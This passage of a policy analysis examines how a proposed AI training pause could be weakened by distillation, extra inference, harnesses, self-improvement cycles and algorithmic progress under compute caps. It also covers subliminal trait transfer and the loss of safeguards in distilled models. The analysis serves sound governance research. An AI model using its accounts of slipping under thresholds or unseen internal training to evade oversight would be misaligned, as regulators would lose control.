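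Eleven days later, Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In June, it also accused Alibaba in a letter to the Senate, which Reuters saw and described in a report carried by Euronext.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Abilities it allegedly sought |
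|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and scoring answers for RL |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic said it had traced the first three campaigns "with high confidence" from network addresses and account data, in some cases with help from other companies. It has not published the data. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, treats the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

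The US government took up the complaint in April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to publish a list of the companies responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum alleging "industrial-scale" campaigns by entities mostly based in China. In July he accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new Kimi K3, and the Treasury secretary said sanctions would be an option. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six developers, claimed that distillation was the core of the developers' strategy, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

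Beijing rejects these accusations. PC Gamer reported that its embassy called the April claims "pure slander". The commerce ministry responded to the September advisory within a day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the claims groundless, said developers everywhere use distillation, and threatened to retaliate if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July, the ministry had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models. It has a point that the practice is common. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

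Public documents show that Chinese developers train models on the output of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on them. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material. The practice is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models.

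The scale, the deception and the effect on Chinese models are much less certain. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong.

The evidence against Kimi K3 is also incomplete. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That suggests K3's training data included text from Claude, but such text is also common on the internet. Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some experts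 doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two launches were so close together. The timing is a good argument against Fable having shaped K3's pretraining, but a weaker one against its use in late fine-tuning, which can take hours.

Anthropic's own figures suggest a limit on what distillation could have contributed. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 1.4 × 10¹¹ tokens, or 1% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. That is a very large amount of data for post-training but very little for pretraining.

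### Three cases for a pause

During a pause, a state could distil its own frozen model into one that needs less compute to run. Developers do this routinely, and the new model is normally a little worse than the teacher, so the state's best capability does not improve, but its capacity grows. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so the student with 14 billion needs under two-fifths of the arithmetic, and the same chips could generate about 2.6 times as much text. The student scores ten points lower on the AIME. A pause meant only to stop the frontier from advancing could allow such distillation, but one meant to limit the total amount of AI work would have to address it.

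A state could instead distil a model that its rival has on the market. This raises the state's own best capability if it is behind, and uses some of the rival's computing power. Most of the American complaints concern deception and broken terms of service. SCSP calls authorization "the key distinction", but that distinction suits a law about theft better than a pause, because a Chinese developer gains as much from a hundred thousand of Claude's answers whether it bought them honestly or through false accounts. An American company that trains on the published weights of Kimi K3 has permission, can use K3's full probabilities, and may gain more per token.

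Finally, a state could train a successor on data written by its own best model. The successor can surpass that model because the developer can select what it learns from. Suppose a model solves a type of problem a quarter of the time. If it makes 16 independent attempts at one such problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%. A program that can check answers keeps the correct ones, and a successor trained on them may learn to solve such problems at the first attempt. Developers can repeat the cycle with the successor as the new teacher, though each round needs a reliable way to check answers.

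The successor could also inherit faults that nobody sees in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same original model on those numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Distilling from a model in the same family may therefore pass on more than distilling from a rival's model, including traits that a safety team would want to remove.

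The MIRI draft would limit a successor trained from scratch to 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, and a fine-tuned descendant of an old model to 10²³ FLOP of post-training. In both cases, inspectors would count the computation in the student's own run, so the limits don't distinguish between a student that remains weaker than its teacher and one that overtakes it.

### Whether the teacher's computation should count

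Training the 32-billion-weight student took at least forty times less computation than R1's RL because DeepSeek had already trained the teacher. The American agencies similarly call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly took. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, said in a 2026 report that distillation lets Chinese developers free-ride on the compute-intensive RL behind American models.

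A rule that counts only the computation in the student's own training run will therefore understate how capable the student is. But adding the teacher's total gives absurd results. Adding V3's computation would put R1's smallest student, which has 1.5 billion weights and scores 29% on the AIME, over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and above the draft's highest limit. The same computation would count again for every other student. And a developer that distils a rival's closed model usually can't know how much computation to report.

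Another option is to add only the computation used to write the data, which the EU's AI Act includes in its recitals. Writing 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens takes R1 about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the total for the 32-billion-weight student would rise by only about an eighth.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain compute budget if the teacher already exists. If a developer must also train the teacher, and wants only one student, ordinary training is generally better. So under a pause, the valuable teachers would mostly be those that existed when it began. Developers would have little reason to train a new one unless it let them get around the cap by splitting their work into runs that each stayed under it.

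The most workable rule may be to count a teacher model's training computation only if it took place after the pause began. A state could then distill its frozen models into versions that are cheaper to run without counting the old computation again, while RL on a new teacher would count towards the total of every model trained on its outputs. This would also close the gap that R1-Zero exposed, where the larger RL run contributed to the final model only through generated text. The rule would not limit distillation of a rival's frozen model, since that model adds no new training computation. Two states that wanted to prevent this would have to restrict access to models or the collection of their outputs.

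### Followers, leaders and a frozen target

Most of the evidence supports the common view that distillation mainly helps followers. R1's students scored below R1. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios conceded in his April memorandum that the copies do not reach the originals' full performance, although they can look comparable on selected tests. IFP adds that a smaller student gains less from the same teacher, as R1's smaller students did on most tests, so a shortage of chips also limits how much a follower can copy.

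Distillation can sometimes help a leader, so the claim is too strong if it rules that out. A leader can train on its own model's best attempts, and can use that model's full output probabilities, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. A follower can also learn coding from one American model and mathematics from another, and so overtake each of them in the subject where that model is weaker. The agencies allege that Chinese companies try to combine the best features of several models, but no public test has isolated the effect of doing so.

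It is also unclear how much of China's progress is due to distillation. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and algorithms. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping adversarial distillation would add about seven months to a lead it puts at about eight months. The companies behind such an estimate have an interest in a high figure. SCSP accepts that the narrower gap in scores isn't enough to tell how much progress came from distillation and how much was independent.

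If the leading developer paused training, a follower would have a fixed set of models to learn from and could take its time. Without a pause, the leader soon replaces any model that the follower is learning from. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. During a pause, the follower's gains would shrink as it approached the leader's models, and copying alone would probably leave it slightly behind.

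The leader would still lose a great deal if its rival only nearly caught up. On the industry estimate, if the leader stopped and its rival did not, the rival would draw level in about eight months with distillation and about fifteen without it. In a reciprocal pause, a lead also protects the leader if the other side breaks the pause, because the leader would resume from ahead. IFP argues that a larger lead would make it easier for American companies to move computing power from automated AI research to alignment and security. A leader that expects to lose its lead through distillation has less reason to agree to a pause and more reason to end one early.

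Distillation also poses a safety risk. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a student model trained on useful answers gets few examples of refusals. If a leading developer paused because its latest model was dangerous, distillation could reproduce some of that model's dangerous abilities in one that anyone can download.

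The leader can protect itself by keeping its strongest models off the market, since nobody can collect answers from a model they can't reach. But it then loses revenue, and everyone else loses the benefits of using those models. It also wouldn't recover the answers rivals have already copied, which remain useful for as long as developers have a model to train on them.

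## More computation when the model runs

A state that stopped all training, including fine-tuning and distillation, would still have its existing models and the chips to run them. A developer can use more computation for each answer, which can improve the answers without changing the model's weights. Ord, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, compares pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee gets for each piece of work. By default, a model writes a report in one go. With ten or a hundred times the computation, it can write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it.

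### Ways to spend more on one task

The most direct method is to have the model write out more reasoning before it answers. The amount of text can be far out of proportion to the problem. Ord reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old child can do in a couple of minutes.

A developer can also run a model on the same task many times and keep one answer. A program may check the answers, another model may score them, or the software may take the most common one, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

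Search applies selection to the parts of a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single attempt succeeds about 11% of the time, and at least one of three full attempts succeeds about 29% of the time. If the software can check every step and allow up to three tries at each, the chance of success rises to 92%, and the model does on average about a quarter more work than in one attempt. Developers look for such checks because of gains like this, though few real tasks have one for every step.

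Other gains come from the software around the model, known as a harness. It controls what the model sees, stores its notes, and runs tools such as a web search or a program the model has written. A harness can also run many copies of the model in parallel as agents, each working on part of a task and using the results of its earlier actions to choose the next one. How much this helps depends on how much of the task can be done in parallel. If a fifth of the work has to be done in sequence, many agents can finish the task at most five times faster than one agent could.

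### What repeated attempts can achieve

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, the chance of success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 230. The number of tries needed is about 2.3 divided by the success rate. If the success rate is zero, more tries don't help.

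Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also passes a share f of the wrong ones, and the software keeps the first answer that passes. However many tries the model gets, the chance that the kept answer is right can't rise above

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The table gives the chance that the final answer is right with a perfect checker and with one that accepts 5% of wrong answers.

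| Tries allowed | p = 10%, perfect checker | p = 10%, 5% of wrong answers pass | p = 1%, perfect checker | p = 1%, 5% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 69% | over 99.9% | 17% |

Harder tasks require more accurate checkers. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a checker that passes one wrong answer in twenty will pass mostly wrong answers, because wrong answers are far more common. Passing only one wrong answer in a thousand would raise the ceiling on accuracy from 17% to 91%.

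Lean, a programming language for proofs, is a nearly perfect checker for mathematics. Its core program either accepts a proof or rejects it. But a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in its report on ten results that OpenAI announced for its GPT-6 Astra model. Some practical tasks also have a built-in check, such as whether a program succeeds in breaking into a computer.

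Tries at the same problem are also less independent than the formula assumes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro attempted a set of 48 research-level mathematics problems twice, once through its web app and once through Epoch AI's own software. The model solved six problems each time and eight in all. If every problem had given it a one-in-eight chance on each try, the expected total would have been about eleven. Models tend to solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so the average success rate on a test overstates how much repeated tries will help.

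### Two cases from September 2026

In two public cases, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, produced better results with the same weights. One improvement came from more attempts, and the other from better software, which took less computation.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test made of 68 problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Thomas Bloom chose the problems for interest and difficulty from 652 on his website. In the official runs, a model gets one try at each problem and may spend up to $300 and three days on it. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra, one of five AI systems tested, scored 3%, or two problems. Epoch AI counts five solved problems when it includes all of Astra's attempts.

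More attempts therefore more than doubled the number of solutions, but five is only 7% of the set. The extra attempts were not made under the fixed conditions, so the comparison doesn't give a rate of return per dollar. Some of the problems Astra missed were solvable, since a later version of Epoch AI's page lists 17 of the 68 as solved, including solutions by people working without AI.

The other case is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores:

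| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its own reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and also used fewer tokens. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

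The adapter probably helped so much because these games have many moves, and a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules again. Tasks with a single question and answer would gain much less, but AI is most useful on long tasks with many steps. A limit on the computation spent on each task would not have caught this improvement, because a developer that switched from the standard harness to the adapter would appear to be using less computation.

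A state that tested its rival's model with a poor harness could also underestimate the model badly. The comparison that spread in September showed Astra scoring 99.9% and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 7.8%, but the earlier model had used the standard harness.

### Diminishing returns

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written by a fellow of MIRI's technical governance programme in his own name, is the longest analysis of how far extra inference can replace training. It estimates that a model of similar scale without reasoning would need ten times the training computation to match reasoning models on three science and mathematics tests. Part of this gain comes from the RL that taught the models to reason, so it is an upper estimate of what longer reasoning alone adds to fixed weights.

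Ruiloba Portilla then collected public results for many models on four tests, and compared each score with the number of tokens the model wrote and the estimated computation used to train it. Scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened out for models from every half-year he examined. Models trained with more computation scored higher at any number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

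He describes this as using 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to save one order of magnitude of training. But his token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so inference may be a slightly better substitute than he says.

The returns also depend on the model and the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per token. Each comparison uses two settings per model, so the ratios are rough, but they fit the idea that weaker models run out of useful things to write sooner on hard problems.

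The evidence for these plateaus is limited in two ways. The number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so a limit measured on older models may not hold for newer ones. Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges that he measured only single runs of each test, without repeated sampling and filtering, which is the method most likely to keep improving results when there is a good checker (see the table above). The evidence of a plateau is therefore strongest for longer reasoning on questions whose answers can't be checked automatically, and weakest for mathematics and software, where a program can check the answers.

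### Ord's argument about thresholds

Extra inference matters to a pause because the thresholds in most proposals count only the computation used in training. The argument in Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) depends on whether a developer uses the extra inference at deployment, to give users better answers, or during training, to produce material for the next model to learn from.

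For inference at deployment, Ord suggests a rule of thumb for a model's effective size, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective size = pretraining + 0.7 × increase in inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would have an effective size, in powers of ten, of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but perform like a model well above it. Even a hundredfold increase in inference would make a model trained at the MIRI draft's highest limit perform like one trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

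Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate is the same as Ord's, since 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7, although he presents his results as weakening this argument. They disagree about how far the exchange continues. Ord pointed out that most techniques reached plateaus, but expected developers to push these back quickly, and cited a 10,000-fold range of computation between o1-mini and o3 on an earlier ARC test. Those were different models, so that range doesn't show what one set of weights can do. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, October 2025) makes a milder claim, that ten times the inference can be worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The two positions are now fairly close. A jump of one order of magnitude is ordinary, but a jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ looks unlikely for most tasks.

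A developer does the computation for pretraining mostly once, but inference requires computation for every answer. If each answer takes a hundred times the computation, the same chips can serve a hundredth as many tasks. A state would therefore have to choose between using a frozen model at its best on a few important problems and using it at its usual level on a great many.

For a few problems the price is tiny. Ord approximates the total computation over a model's life, leaving post-training aside, as

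N × D + d × N × I

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers and I the number of tokens in each. He takes 10¹² weights, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer as typical of a model at GPT-4's level. Running costs overtake pretraining only after ten billion answers. A single answer with 100,000 times the usual tokens would cost a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining run. A government that wanted one weapon design or one break-in could afford that easily, if the model could make use of so much computation. Ord adds in the October report that this changes the risk from stolen weights. They become less valuable to a thief who wants to run a large service and more dangerous with one who needs a handful of very good answers.

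Adding inference to the thresholds would be awkward because, as Ord puts it, the present rules regulate dangerous objects, and a threshold that included inference would have to regulate dangerous uses. The legality of running a model would depend on how long its answer was. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that developers have post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. The MIRI draft's 10²³ limit on post-training has a similar effect on new work, but it wouldn't affect models that already reason well when a pause begins.

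### Amplification and distillation

Inference during training raises a different problem because its gains end up in the weights, so every later answer benefits without extra computation. The section on distillation described a successor that learns from its teacher's best attempts. Repeating that cycle can produce large gains, and the best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

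AlphaGo Zero started with a model that looked at a position and guessed the best move and the likely winner. A search program then called this model thousands of times per move to look ahead, and the model played much better with the search than without it. Ord, following the researcher Paul Christiano, calls this amplification. After the amplified model had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the model to guess the search's chosen moves without searching. The improved model then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated.

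Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. With search, its rating was 5,185, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

Nobody has publicly shown that language models can improve this way. Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so results can be checked perfectly, but most of what people want from language models can't be. Ord lists several ways the cycle might fail, including plateauing early and needing ever larger models to absorb each round. Ruiloba Portilla finds the evidence circumstantial but harder to dismiss than the case about deployment. Developers have been building smaller models that are cheap to run, and his median estimate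 is that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability falls about 73-fold a year. He can't tell from public data whether any company runs the full cycle.

The cost would probably fall more slowly under a pause, because some of the decline comes from new models that replace larger ones. The cycle would still fit under the MIRI limits. Writing 800,000 examples with R1 takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so writing 16 versions of each to select from takes about 5 × 10²¹. Training the 32-billion-weight student adds about 2 × 10²¹. One round therefore takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft's approval threshold even if inspectors count the writing.

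The EU's rules would count the writing, but Ord notes that they require oversight only when a company deploys the model. A developer could complete several rounds internally, and neither the public nor its rivals would know how strong its best model had become.

### Declaring and testing inference budgets

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes governing inference without a threshold. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model, and evaluators would test for dangerous abilities at that budget instead of a standard one. Providers would also log the model's full reasoning in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request.

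Testing at the maximum budget is clearly right, because scores change so much with the budget. But a budget per call limits very little, since a harness can make any number of calls. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a cybersecurity agent that passes a safety test in isolation, then uses code execution and web access to work through a target's weak points one by one. The declaration also can't bind people who download the weights and run them on their own chips. For those users, Caparelli Piochi suggests a disclosure in the model's documentation.

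The paper overstates one point that bears on a pause. It warns that a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls, and that total inference can far exceed the computation used in training. This can be true of all the inference for a popular service, but a single task can't come close. On R1, 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a millionth of what DeepSeek used to train it. An inspector trying to find one dangerous task among ordinary ones would have very little computation to look for.

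### How the MIRI draft treats inference

The MIRI draft sets no limit on inference. Its definition of a training run requires optimizing a model's parameters, so longer reasoning, repeated attempts and parallel agents all fall outside the FLOP limits. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes post-training but explicitly excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

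It is less clear whether the treaty would ban research on such methods. Article VIII restricts improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI, but according to the commentary by Scher and colleagues, the ban would also need to cover algorithms for inference. Designing something like the adapter that took Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% might therefore be legal under the article's text but banned under the commentary. The commentary on Article XIII recommends that the treaty's technical body watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better, so that it can lower the training limits in response. Lower limits would restrain future models, but the old model would remain as capable as the new method had made it.

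Scher and colleagues accept that the exemption would not hold if a developer had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Governments would then have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures than the draft contains. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously that dangerous, at least as far as advancing superintelligence was concerned. This is one of their main reasons for wanting a halt soon, and the judgment is now more than a year old. Astra's September results don't show that it is dangerous in this sense, but they do mean that anyone making the judgment again would have to test the model with good software and a large budget.

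Controlling inference would also be much harder than controlling training. Scher and colleagues say it is far easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. AI companies already scan their customers' requests for signs of weapons development, but it is unclear how much they miss. A government would also be reluctant to let a rival read such requests.

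### The case for leaving inference free

The strongest argument for exempting inference is that people get no benefit from AI without it. A pause that covered inference would shut down the coding assistants, translation services and medical tools that people already use, and cut off most of the revenue that pays for the chips. Governments would find such a pause much harder to accept and maintain. The MIRI draft uses the exemption as an incentive. Members may keep running their chips under supervision and may buy new ones, while states outside the agreement face a presumption that they can't.

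Ord argues that abilities gained from extra inference are expensive at first, so researchers can study them before they become cheap enough to change the economy. During a pause, safety teams could run a frozen model at a thousand times its normal inference budget to see what a cheaper successor might do.

The exemption favours whichever side has more chips. If the United States and China both stopped pretraining and moved their chips to inference, the side with more chips could run more agents, make more attempts at hard problems and write more training data. US restrictions on chip sales are meant to preserve the American advantage, so China would have reason to ask for something in return. Article VI of the MIRI draft could help. It lets the two countries, by consensus, limit the number of AI chips made each year, which would restrict the growth of inference everywhere without anyone inspecting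 what the chips were running.

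## Algorithmic research with small experiments

Developers can also use the chips that run a frozen model to test better ways to train the next one. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. Five months later DeepSeek released V3, which performed about as well or better and took 2.79 million. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare the two to argue that models could keep improving even if computing power stopped growing. The companies also used different chips and data, so the elevenfold difference in chip-hours is only a rough measure of how much better DeepSeek's methods were. But DeepSeek had developed several of V3's methods on much smaller models, and a limit on large training runs would not have stopped that work.

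### Effective compute

Effective compute expresses better methods as if they were extra computation:

effective compute = C × E

Here C is the size of the training run in FLOP, and E is the factor by which better methods have cut the FLOP needed for a given capability since a reference date. If methods improve g-fold each year, E is g raised to the number of years since that date.

An inspector can calculate C, but nobody can measure E directly. Researchers infer E from the results of many models, and their estimates of g range from 3 to 60.

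### From a small run to a frontier model

Researchers first test most ideas on models far smaller than commercial products. For example, Sanderson and colleagues tested layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a model to keep training stable. They trained a small model without it for 50,000 steps and noted the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The same model with layer normalization reached that loss in about 27,000 steps, so the change was equivalent to using 1.8 times as much computation. Researchers call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

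The researcher then has to test the change together with others, because gains overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but using them all together gave only 7.9×. The researcher also trains models of several sizes, fits a curve and extrapolates it to the size she cares about. If the gain seems to hold, her company tries the change in a medium-sized run before it risks a large one.

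Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, moved from experiments to a large training run in 2024. The paper that introduced it in April used about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP for its experiments, according to Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). DeepSeek's own experiments used another 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. In December, DeepSeek released V3, which used the method in a training run of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

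### Three ways to estimate the rate

The MIRI draft and Barnett's 2025 study both rely on an estimate that methods improve about threefold a year. To make it, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and an older standard collection. They fitted the scores to a scaling law:

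L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff is the model's number of weights and D_eff is its number of training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's release date. The fit therefore separates the improvement due to larger models and more data from the improvement over time. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

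By this method, the computation needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Most writers round this to a 3-fold improvement per year, within a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 in 2025 and a figure of about 3 from a study of AI prices. The estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out post-training. It also does not cleanly separate the effect of time from that of scale, because developers were training larger models every year.

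Epoch AI's later figure, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), avoids part of that problem. It combines many tests into one capability score and models the score as

score = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training computation and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, Epoch AI looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each generation at several sizes with a single recipe, so differences within a generation show the effect of size alone. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell about sixfold a year.

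This estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone would give a rate of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a rate of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The same data suggest that if training compute stopped growing, better methods alone would raise the score by about 0.3 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The actual frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, so on these figures more than half of the yearly progress would continue if methods kept improving as fast as before.

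The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft. He measured catch-up progress, meaning how fast the computation needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, he listed the models that reached that score with less training computation than any earlier one, and fitted a line to their computation over time. For a score of 30, five such models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, and the computation fell 17-fold a year. The median across the scores was 16-fold, and a mean weighted by Scher's judgment of which scores to trust was nearly 60-fold.

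The individual slopes behind these figures range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One critic objected that a couple of unusually inefficient models were driving the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted this but still thought the figures were too high, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests and because reasoning models move part of their compute from training to inference. Both agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up. Scher expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

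Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for much of what these methods measure, and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

If methods improve g-fold a year, a hundredfold gain takes ln(100) / ln(g) years, after which a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what used to take 10²⁶. The table also gives the time for a sixteenfold gain, because the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored and, after that gain, one chip can do the work of 16.

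| Yearly gain | Basis | Years to a hundredfold gain | Years until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6× | Capability scores of frontier models | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The treaty's cap began to weaken before anyone could sign it, because algorithms have kept improving since MIRI published the draft thirteen months ago. Even if algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today matches one of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of that time. The draft lists DeepSeek-R1, which was then close to the frontier, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

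The catch-up rates probably describe only the early part of a pause. Some of the fastest catch-up comes from distillation, which helps less as followers approach the leading models, which the pause has frozen. The largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, so a cap of 10²⁴ leaves at least a hundredfold gap in training compute for small models to close with the help of existing large ones. Once they had closed it, progress would depend on new ideas alone, and the slower estimates would be the better guide. A cap close to the frontier would leave much less room for catch-up.

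*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that as algorithmic progress erodes a treaty's training limit, the treaty would have to lower the limit to keep dangerous models out of reach in monitored data centres. Developers could eventually train such models elsewhere, on clusters too small for anyone to track. Barnett considers this progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method that researchers around the world already know.

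The parties could avoid restricting research by lowering the cap as methods improve. If methods became 3 times as efficient each year, the parties would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in just over four years. The limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate, from a machine that cost about $500,000 in 2025 to an ordinary desktop computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

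### What researchers could have found under a cap

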